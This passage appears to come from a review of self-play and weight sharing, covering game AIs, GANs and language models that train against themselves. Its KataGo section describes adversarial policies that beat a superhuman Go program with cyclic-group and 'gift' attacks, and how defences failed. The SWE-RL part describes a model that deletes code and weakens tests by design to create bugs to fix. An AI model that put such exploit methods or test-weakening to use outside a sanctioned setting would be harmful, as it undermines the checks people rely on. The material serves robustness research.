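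Pollack and Blair also compared self-play with training against each of three fixed opponents, using a modified version of this method throughout. Averaged over four runs, self-play did better than training against any of them. The learner soon had little left to learn from a weak fixed opponent, while a strong one beat it too often at first. The result supports training against an opponent that improves alongside the learner, but the experiment didn't test whether that opponent should share the learner's weights.

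Pollack and Blair think backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play because the dice push games into varied positions and keep the result uncertain until late. In chess or tic-tac-toe, a champion might keep its place by steering every game towards a draw, leaving challengers no weakness to exploit. They call this a "Mediocre Stable State", in which neither side gains by changing but the network stops improving.

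### Old opponents in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. One set of about 159 million weights controlled all five heroes on a team, with an input that identified the hero. The same weights also controlled the opposing team in 80% of training games, and an older version did in the other 20%. Each team's reward was its own score minus the other team's, which made the game zero-sum.

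The older versions were there to prevent "strategy collapse", in which the network forgets how to handle varied opponents because a few tactics suffice against its recent self. The program saved a copy every ten iterations and gave each copy $i$ a score $q_i$. It chose copies with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the current network lost to a copy, the copy's score stayed the same. If it won, the score changed to

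$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $\eta$ is 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how rarely the program picks some copies. If the current network beats copy $i$ with probability $w_i$, the copy's expected loss of score per game against the pool is $p_i \cdot w_i \cdot \eta/(N p_i) = \eta w_i/N$, which depends only on the win rate. Copies that have become easy to beat therefore fade out, while those that still cause trouble keep returning.

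OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes available. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games over four days, though in 3,140 of those wins the human team abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it. The main experiments in Berner and colleagues' paper vary other things, such as batch size and the age of the training data, so these results do not measure how much playing against older versions of the network helped.

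### Exploiters in AlphaStar

An old copy of a network can expose a weakness only if it happens to exploit that weakness. DeepMind therefore also trained *exploiters*, opponents meant to beat a particular model, when it developed AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a league of strategies and counter-strategies, each with its own neural network.

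KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) sets out who played whom:

| Type of agent | Trains against |
|---|---|
| Main agents | Themselves and all frozen past players |
| Main exploiters | The main agents |
| League exploiters | All frozen past players |

All three types of agent began from supervised learning and added frozen copies of themselves to the league from time to time. After adding a copy, the exploiters could return to their supervised starting weights, which presumably helped them find a new weakness instead of refining their attack on the last one. Main agents shared weights with their opponent when they played themselves, but not when they played exploiters. The exploiters and their targets still had a common origin, so their networks were not wholly independent.

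Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, attributed this tactic to ordinary reinforcement learning and "especially" to the exploiters.

DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races. This ranking reflects the whole training system, including the initial supervised training, so it does not show how much the exploiters contributed.

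### A whole population in one network

A league with many networks is expensive to store and train. *NeuPL* (2022) describes a method that puts the whole population into one network and uses an extra input to select a member:

$$\Pi_\theta(a \mid s, \sigma_i)$$

Here $s$ is what the player observes, $a$ is an action, and $\sigma_i$ is a list of how often member $i$ faces each member of the population during training. In a population of three, $\sigma_2 = (1, 0, 0)$ selects a policy that trains only against member 1, and $\sigma_3 = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ selects one that trains equally against members 1 and 2. The list works like a role label, except that it specifies which opponents to prepare for instead of which side to play.

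All members share every weight, and training improves them at the same time. Unlike OpenAI Five's saved copies, the earlier strategies are not frozen, so they can benefit from anything the network learns later. They could also drift, so the method keeps training each one against its own mix of opponents.

The natural comparison for neural population learning (NeuPL) is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an older method that builds its population one policy at a time. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) lists two differences: NeuPL uses a shared network, and it trains all its policies concurrently. A head-to-head test therefore could not isolate the effect of sharing the network, because the training schedule would also differ.

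A later paper, *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024), extends this approach to games that are not symmetric or zero-sum and relies less on simultaneous learning. Each new policy learns against co-players that stay fixed for that round. The shared network, which still stores the whole population, learns to imitate the new policy as it develops.

### Exploiting KataGo

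The clearest evidence of what self-play can miss comes from the attack on KataGo by Wang, Gleave and colleagues in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and its latest version had used more than 15,000 GPU-days of training. It learns much as AlphaZero does, with one network playing both colours.

Wang and colleagues trained an exploiter, with its own randomly initialised network, against a fixed KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or calculate gradients through them. The exploiter learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against versions that searched more before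 each move.

The first exploiter, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. The researchers then added a fixed rule to block such passes, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

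A second exploiter, trained against the patched version, found a more serious weakness. It coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts that it will win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. This exploiter used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. Its win rates against KataGo without the patch were:

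| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helps, but too slowly to be a practical defence, since a single move at 10 million positions takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

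The exploiter beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong humans, but the exploiter plays poor Go and loses even to human amateurs. Some earlier work had argued that such rock-paper-scissors cycles become less important as players get stronger.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the exploiter's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that handicap would almost never lose.

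The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still modeled KataGo's replies. Human players also used the method successfully against both programs and against FineArt and Sai.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter further, it won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

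*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-picked positions, which by then had run for much longer and covered more forms of the attack.

The second defence took nine rounds of training. In each round, a defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and then a separate attacker network learned to beat the new defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

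The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one using only games it played against itself, and they estimate that it reaches the level of top human players when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

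All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Attacker | Positions the defender searches per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 network | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
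| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, expecting to take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The other attacks are all cyclic and differ mainly in the shape of the ring and the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to counter, but the networks' defences against one variant did not work well against others.

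In the nine-round experiment, the defenders retained their ability to beat earlier attackers but lost to variations they had not trained against. When searching at least 16 positions per move, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The training also made defenders harder to attack, since the separately trained attacker nearly always lost once the defender searched 4,096 positions. But finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

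### Whether shared weights caused the weakness

When one network plays both colours, an error in its forecasts can persist because the same forecasts guide both players' searches. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the player who owns the ring has no reason to defend it, and the opponent's search predicts that an attack will fail. The games that would correct the forecast are then rarely played. An exploiter with its own network can produce different forecasts. In a game that Wang and colleagues examined, the exploiter's forecasts were less confident than KataGo's and changed more slowly.

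But two separate networks could make the same error independently. The transformer had a different design, shared no weights with KataGo and never trained on its games, yet it also misjudged cyclic positions, as did several other Go programs. If two such networks had trained only against each other, both might have rated the rings as safe, so neither would have exploited the other's mistake.

Training against past copies would probably not have helped much either. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on the latest KataGo also worked well, without search, on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, though it did not transfer well to a much earlier version. Most of the copies in a pool like OpenAI Five's would therefore have had the same weakness.

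The exploiter found an attack that self-play had missed, but separate weights were only one of its advantages. It also faced a target that did not adapt, could query that target during its own search, and did not need to play good Go against anyone else. An exploiter that started as a copy of KataGo but kept those other advantages might have found the same attack.

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. They suggest, but do not test, that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. Researchers could test this with a matched comparison between one network playing both sides and two separate networks, measuring how much compute a new exploiter needs to beat each. If the two separate networks were no harder to exploit, the weakness would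 lie in self-play more generally, not in the shared weights.

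## Generators and discriminators with shared weights

In Go, the rules decide who won regardless of what the network predicts, but in a generative adversarial network (GAN), one of the two players supplies the score. A generator turns random noise into pictures, and a discriminator estimates how likely each picture is to be real. The discriminator trains to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator trains to raise the discriminator's estimate for its own pictures. Ideally, training ends when the generated pictures have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can only guess.

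Sharing weights gives the generator a second way to succeed. Let $G_\theta(z)$ be the picture made from noise $z$ and $D_\theta$ the estimated chance that it is real. A common form of the generator's loss is

$$-\log D_\theta\big(G_\theta(z)\big)$$

The shared weights $\theta$ appear twice in the generator's loss, once in the generator and once in the discriminator. An update can therefore lower the loss either by improving the picture or by making the discriminator accept whatever the generator makes. In an ordinary GAN, the generator's update doesn't change the discriminator's weights, so it can lower the loss only by improving the picture.

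A stop-gradient on the discriminator prevents the generator's loss from directly training the discriminator to be more lenient, but the generator's update still changes the shared weights, which can make the discriminator more lenient or stricter as a side effect.

### The Idempotent Generative Network

*Idempotent Generative Network* (Shocher, Dravid and colleagues, 2023) describes a "self-adversarial" model in which one function $f$ acts as both generator and discriminator. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once, as with taking an absolute value. The network takes a picture-sized input and returns a picture of the same size. It should turn noise into a realistic picture and return a realistic picture unchanged.

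The second requirement lets the network act as a discriminator. Its verdict on an input $y$ is the *drift*, the distance between the input and the output:

$$\delta_\theta(y) = D\big(y, f_\theta(y)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a distance, such as the average squared difference between pixels. Low drift means that the network treats $y$ as real. The network acts as the generator when it receives noise and as the discriminator when it receives its own output, without a role label.

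Training combines three losses, in which $\theta'$ is a frozen copy of the current weights:

| Loss | Formula | Equivalent in a GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $\delta_\theta(x)$ for a real picture $x$ | The discriminator learns to accept real pictures |
| Idempotence | $\delta_{\theta'}(f_\theta(z))$ | The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator accepts |
| Tightness | $-\delta_\theta(f_{\theta'}(z))$ | The discriminator learns to reject generated pictures |

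Without the frozen copy and the tightness loss, the network could satisfy the other two losses perfectly by returning every input unchanged. It would then accept every input, including noise it had not turned into a picture.

The idempotence loss applies $f$ twice, so its gradient can reach the weights by two paths. The inner path changes how the network makes the picture, and the outer path changes how it judges the picture. A network with one weight shows why they need separating. Suppose every real example is the number 0 and $f(y) = wy$. Reconstruction is then perfect for any $w$. The ideal is $w = 0$, which turns all noise into 0, and the failure is $w = 1$, which accepts everything. For $z = 1$ and squared distance, the drift of the output is

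$$\underbrace{w^2}_{\text{inner}}\;\underbrace{(1-w)^2}_{\text{outer}}$$

At $w = 0.8$, the slope is 0.064 through the inner factor and −0.256 through the outer one. Gradient descent on their sum raises $w$ towards 1, where the network fails by copying its input. The outer slope is $w/(1-w)$ times as large in magnitude as the inner one, and this ratio grows as $w$ approaches 1. If the outer application is frozen, only the slope of 0.064 remains and $w$ falls. A tightness loss with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.0256 to that slope, so $w$ falls faster.

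### One training step

Shocher and colleagues publish the training code for their experiment on handwritten digits. Each step does the following:

1. Take a batch of real pictures $x$ and draw noise $z$ of the same shape.
2. Load the current weights into a second network, `f_copy`.
3. Compute $f(x)$ and $f(z)$.
4. Make a detached version of $f(z)$, which has the same pixels but passes no gradient back to the weights that produced them.
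5. Apply $f$ to the detached picture. This gives the tightness loss, which can train only the outer application.
6. Apply `f_copy` to the original $f(z)$. This gives the idempotence loss, which can train only the inner application.
7. Add the reconstruction loss, the idempotence loss and 0.1 times the tightness loss.
8. Compute the gradient of the total and update $f$ once.

Detaching would not work in step 6, because the gradient must travel back through the outer application for the generator to learn how to change the picture. The copy lets the gradient through, but the optimiser does not update the copy's weights. GANs usually alternate between updating the generator and the discriminator, whereas this method adds both roles' gradients in a single step.

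Pushing outputs apart is easier than bringing them together, so Shocher and colleagues cap the tightness loss at a multiple of the current reconstruction loss. Once the loss reaches the cap, moving an already rejected image further away does not improve it.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Shocher and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the generated distribution matches the real one. They assume that the network has enough capacity for a single set of weights to minimise two objectives at once, with the frozen copy held at those same weights. One is the idempotence loss. The other combines reconstruction and tightness, and they write it as

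$$\int \delta_\theta(y)\,\big(P_x(y) - \lambda_t P_{\theta'}(y)\big)\,dy$$

where $P_x$ is the real distribution, $P_{\theta'}$ the generated one and $\lambda_t$ the weight on tightness. The best drift is zero where the bracket is positive and as large as possible where it is negative. The idempotence loss then measures how often the network generates pictures in the negative region. With $\lambda_t = 1$, that never happens only if the distributions are identical, because the probabilities in each add up to one.

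The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches it. The ideal drift also jumps between zero and its maximum, which a continuous network cannot reproduce.

In practice, Shocher and colleagues use a smaller $\lambda_t$ to avoid instability. It is a tenth of the reconstruction weight for the digits and an eighth for faces (2.5 against 20). This may have a drawback. With $\lambda_t = 0.1$, the bracket in the same formula turns negative only when the network makes a picture more than ten times as often as it occurs in the data, so a network that produced just a tenth of the real variety could have no idempotence loss.

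The experiments were small, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, at 64 × 64. Shocher and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures are often blurry and not competitive with the state of the art. The model can also undergo mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of picture. But it could turn sketches and greyscale photographs into natural-looking faces without training on either, and applying it a second time often repaired flaws such as holes in digits.

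### Removing the adversarial loss

In *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling*, Al-Jaff, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) keep the single network but drop the tightness loss. They blame the opposing losses for oscillation during training, mode collapse and the original's need for careful weight tuning.

In the replacement, the network generates many candidates from noise for each real picture, and training pulls the nearest candidate towards that picture. Because this happens for every real picture, the network cannot ignore part of the data. Training still uses the reconstruction loss and a modified idempotence loss.

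On MNIST, coverage, the share of real digits with a generated digit nearby, rose from 0.39 to 0.58. A distance between the statistics of real and generated digits, for which lower is better, fell from 359 to 279. The original network's score levelled off at around 40,000 training steps and then deteriorated sharply. On a set of only 100 faces, that network collapsed or cycled through a few kinds of face, even after an extensive search for better loss weights.

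Both versions use one network, so the comparison tests the effect of the opposing losses, not weight sharing. GANs with separate networks are also prone to instability and mode collapse. The new method adds computation because it compares each real digit with 2,560 candidates.

### A shared encoder that stops learning

*Meta Internal Learning* (2021), by Bensadoun, Gur and colleagues, describes a system that reads a picture and produces a small GAN that makes variations on it. An encoder summarises the picture, and further layers, called heads, turn the summary into the weights of the generator and discriminator. The paper proves that this design can fail if the generator and discriminator share one encoder.

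The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ is the discriminator's average score for generated patches minus its average score for real ones. The generator minimises it and the discriminator maximises it. The discriminator also has a smoothness penalty, $L_{lip}$, which discourages its score from changing sharply when the input changes slightly. If both sides update the shared encoder $\theta_e$ by gradient descent with equal step sizes, its total change is proportional to

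$$-\nabla_{\theta_e} L_{adv} + \nabla_{\theta_e} L_{adv} - \lambda_1 \nabla_{\theta_e} L_{lip} = -\lambda_1 \nabla_{\theta_e} L_{lip}$$

The adversarial terms cancel, as in the games with a single shared strategy, so only the smoothness penalty trains the encoder. A discriminator that always outputs zero minimizes this penalty because its output never changes.

The proof in the appendix then covers the case of an encoder that outputs zero for every picture. The heads multiply that output by their own weights, so the generator and discriminator receive all-zero weights and also output zero. Changing a head's weights has no effect because they are still multiplied by zero, and the smoothness penalty is already at its minimum. No weight receives a gradient, so the system stays in this state.

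In the main text, Bensadoun and colleagues make the looser claim that any discriminator with zero output is an equilibrium. But a discriminator can also output zero when only its last layer is zero. If its encoder and earlier layers still respond differently to real and generated patches, the last layer receives a gradient and can recover, so the appendix's proof does not cover that case.

The cancellation also depends on how each side computes its update. In the proof, each side takes the full gradient of $L_{adv}$ through the shared encoder, including the part that passes through its opponent. If each side's update ignored how the encoder affects the other side, the two terms would generally not cancel. The frozen copy in the Idempotent Generative Network separates the updates in a similar way.

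Bensadoun and colleagues also examine an encoder that learns from the generator's loss and the smoothness penalty, while only the discriminator's head learns from the discriminator's side of the adversarial loss. Nothing cancels exactly, but the zero encoder remains an equilibrium. Training also pushes the encoder to make the discriminator accept generated patches, which is the same problem as with the shared GAN loss above.

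Their analysis leaves out the full system's reconstruction loss, which would give a shared encoder something else to learn from. They also don't prove that training would end up at the zero point, but they consider it likely and chose separate encoders.

### A case where sharing helped

Sharing between a generator and a discriminator worked well in *ELECTRA*, a method for training language models that Clark, Luong and colleagues published in 2020. The generator fills in blanked-out words, and the discriminator marks which words in the result differ from the original text. They compared three versions with equally large networks, using GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

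| Weights in common | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6 |
| Word embeddings only | 84.3 |
| All encoder weights | 84.4 |

Sharing only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the network, brought nearly all the benefit of sharing all the weights. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because training the generator adjusts the embeddings of the whole vocabulary at every step, while training the discriminator adjusts only those of words in the text it sees. Sharing all the weights would also have required the two networks to be the same size, and a smaller generator worked better, so they shared only the embeddings.

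ELECTRA trains its generator to predict the missing word, not to fool the discriminator. If the generator gets the word right, the discriminator should label it as original. The generator therefore gains nothing if the discriminator misses replaced words. The result shows that the two tasks can use the same knowledge, but it is weak evidence about networks with opposing rewards.

### Training only the discriminator

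Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, avoid the conflict by never training the generator as such. Their method applies to models that can calculate, at least approximately, how probable they consider a given picture. It starts with two copies of a trained model. The frozen copy, $p_{ref}$, generates the fake pictures, and the live copy, $p_\theta$, serves as the discriminator through the formula

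$$d_\theta(x) = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{ref}(x)}\right) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x) + p_{ref}(x)}$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If the live copy considers a picture three times as probable as the frozen copy does, the estimated chance that it is real is 75%. The best possible discriminator is $p_{data}/(p_{data} + p_{ref})$, so the live copy reaches it exactly when $p_\theta$ equals the real distribution. By learning to recognise real pictures, it also becomes a better generator.

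Training raises the probability that the live copy assigns to real pictures and lowers the probability it assigns to fake ones. No term in the objective rewards accepting fakes, so training does not push the discriminator to favour the generator. After each round, the improved live copy replaces the frozen one and generates the next fakes.

Zheng and colleagues measured picture quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower values better. FID fell from 1.85 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. Continuing the original training on CIFAR-10 brought no improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain there. The best results took dozens of rounds. Each round needed less than 1% of the original training and kept the best model from several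 settings.

They also report that an earlier method, which guides the same CIFAR-10 model with a separate discriminator network, reached 1.64, while theirs reached 1.58 after one round. The earlier method uses its discriminator while generating pictures instead of retraining the generator, so weight sharing is not the only difference between the two. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same objective for models that generate text.

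### Self-adversarial flow models

A flow model turns noise into a picture over many steps, often 40 to 100, using a network to compute the direction of each step. Two recent methods train such a network to generate the picture in one step. The network also learns to model its own outputs, and it needs a label to distinguish the two tasks.

*TwinFlow* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the sign of the time input to switch one network between two tasks. The network learns the path from noise to real pictures at positive times and the path from noise to its own one-step pictures at negative times. Comparing its predictions at $t$ and $-t$ for the same noisy picture shows which change would make the output more like the real data and less like the model's current output. TwinFlow applies a stop-gradient to that comparison and adjusts only the one-step output, so the network cannot reduce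 this loss by altering the comparison.

TwinFlow's main benefit was that it used less memory. Comparable methods keep three models in memory, which are the generator, a model of real pictures and a model of generated ones. Three full copies of Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion weights, did not fit on the hardware, but TwinFlow could train the whole model. After longer training, TwinFlow scored 0.89 in one step on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt. The original model scored 0.87 with 100 network evaluations.

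The best of the three-model methods scored 0.81 in one step, but Cheng and colleagues had to reduce its model of generated pictures to a small adapter to fit it in memory. The comparison therefore shows what sharing makes possible when memory is limited, but not whether sharing beats a full-sized separate model. With a much smaller network, adding the TwinFlow losses raised the one-step score from 0.80 to 0.83 but lowered the two-step score from 0.85 to 0.84.

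Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting*, describe APEX, which leaves the time input alone and marks the role by changing the prompt. If $c$ is the list of numbers that represents the prompt, the network models its own outputs under $c_{fake} = ac + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. They tested how different the two prompts need to be, and these are the one-step GenEval scores:

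| Added constant $b$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = -0.5$ | $a = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Halving the prompt's numbers doesn't change its direction, and the score collapses. Reversing the numbers or adding a large constant prevents the collapse. The likely reason is role leakage. If the network treats the two prompts as similar, learning to reproduce its own flawed pictures under one also teaches it to produce them under the other. This is unusually direct evidence that role labels must differ enough for the network to tell the roles apart.

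Training the network on its own outputs contributed to APEX's results. Without that loss, the score of the 20-billion-weight version fell from 0.83 to 0.69. It is less clear whether the method is adversarial. A stop-gradient fixes the network's prediction under $c_{fake}$, and training pulls the main output towards a mixture of that prediction and the real picture. TwinFlow, in contrast, pushes the output away from what the network predicts for its own pictures.

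Separate discriminators remain a strong alternative where memory allows. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a learned discriminator to the later training of SiT, an existing flow model. This reduced SiT's FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance, a common technique for improving images during generation.

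## Word games and self-set problems

Most of the claimed gains in ability from self-play with shared weights come from language models that play word games against themselves or solve problems they invent. The researchers usually want to improve reasoning on other tasks rather than to build a stronger player, which was the goal with AlphaZero, so they measure progress on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests.

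### Adversarial Taboo

In Adversarial Taboo, the secret-word game that Cheng and colleagues used, the attacker may say anything about the topic except the word itself. The defender wins by announcing a correct guess and loses by announcing a wrong one or by saying the word unknowingly. If nobody wins within five turns, the game is a tie. A program determines the winner by searching the text for the word, so the game needs no judge.

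The models first imitated games that GPT-4 had played against itself, because small open models didn't reliably follow the rules. Three rounds of self-play followed. In each round, a new frozen copy of the model played one game against itself for each of about 50,000 words, and the live model trained on those games. Generating the games in advance takes less compute than generating them during training, but they come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The training also included 52,000 ordinary instruction examples to preserve general ability.

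These are the average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning:

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction examples only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Imitation and instruction examples account for more than half of the total gain. One round of self-play beats instruction examples alone by only 0.5 points for LLaMA and 0.3 for Baichuan.

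Cheng and colleagues credit the adversarial rules for part of the benefit because LLaMA ended up below its original score after self-play on two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. In Twenty Questions, however, the drop came from the imitation stage, which lowered the score to 46.43. Self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, almost as much as the 1.47 points that the first round of Adversarial Taboo added to its own starting score. Self-play lowered the score in Guess My City, but that game covers a narrow range of topics.

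### From poker to mathematics

SPIRAL's model plays tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation games against itself. Unlike the Taboo models, it keeps playing new rounds throughout training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7%, while self-play on poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

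Models that had already received more training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Some of the large improvement in base models may therefore come from learning to use abilities they already had.

To explain the transfer, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for reasoning habits in games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose, but that doesn't show that the model learned them from the games.

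SPIRAL depends heavily on keeping a separate reward average for each role. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 steps, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and blame noisy updates.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against a random opponent. Against a fixed Gemini model, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but reasoning improved less than under self-play, which suggests that the model learned to exploit that opponent. The self-play model won about 51% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. They present this as evidence of a steady challenge, though a model that had stopped improving would also win about half. Like Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment, the comparison with fixed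 opponents suggests that an adapting opponent is better, but it doesn't test whether the two players should share weights.

### Setting problems and solving them

Another approach replaces the two players with a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model in both roles on problems about short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

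For the first two kinds of problem, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the correct output. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs. The solver then makes several attempts, and Python checks each one. The proposer's prompt includes some of its past problems and an instruction to write something different.

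Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average across coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, although its only starting problem was one trivial program. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the training problems were about code. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion.

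*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to real software. Under one prompt, a 32-billion-weight model from Meta breaks a working code repository by deleting code or undoing past changes, then removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug. Under another prompt, the same model receives the broken code and tries to repair it, using the missing tests as a description of what the code should do. Automatic checks reject a bug if too few tests fail or if any changed file is unrelated to the failures. Failed repairs become new bugs for the model to fix.

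This training added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real programming tasks. It also beat training on human-written issue descriptions and tests in the same repositories.

### Why the roles are only partly opposed

Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero gives the proposer

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

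and gives the solver 1 for each correct answer, which averages $s$. Leaving aside penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, the two rewards add up to 1 whenever at least one attempt succeeds. Within that range, one role's gain is the other's loss. If every attempt fails, both get nothing, so they have a common interest in avoiding unsolvable problems.

The balance between these incentives depends on the number of attempts. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's expected reward is

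$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver's success rate is about 26%. Below that rate, both roles gain if the problem becomes easier, but above it the proposer gains if the problem becomes harder. Zhao and colleagues say that their reward favours moderate difficulty, but the success rate that maximises it moves towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

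Self-play SWE-RL gives the bug-writer a reward of $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, or −0.8 if all or none succeed. This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and then lowered by 0.8, so for valid bugs both rewards favour the same difficulty.

The proposer and solver write different texts, so their updates don't cancel exactly, unlike those in the design that Nie and colleagues analysed. The updates may still interfere with each other, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be why training the proposer helped so little. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with both roles trained and to 45.4 with only the solver trained.

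Wei and colleagues replaced their difficulty-based reward with one that depended only on whether a bug passed the automatic checks. The results were almost as good, so the opposition between the roles contributed little. In both experiments, the proposer still changed as the solver learned, because the two roles shared weights. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses a frozen language model to rewrite problems instead of training a proposer, and uses the current solver's results to decide which revisions to keep.

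### One model or two copies

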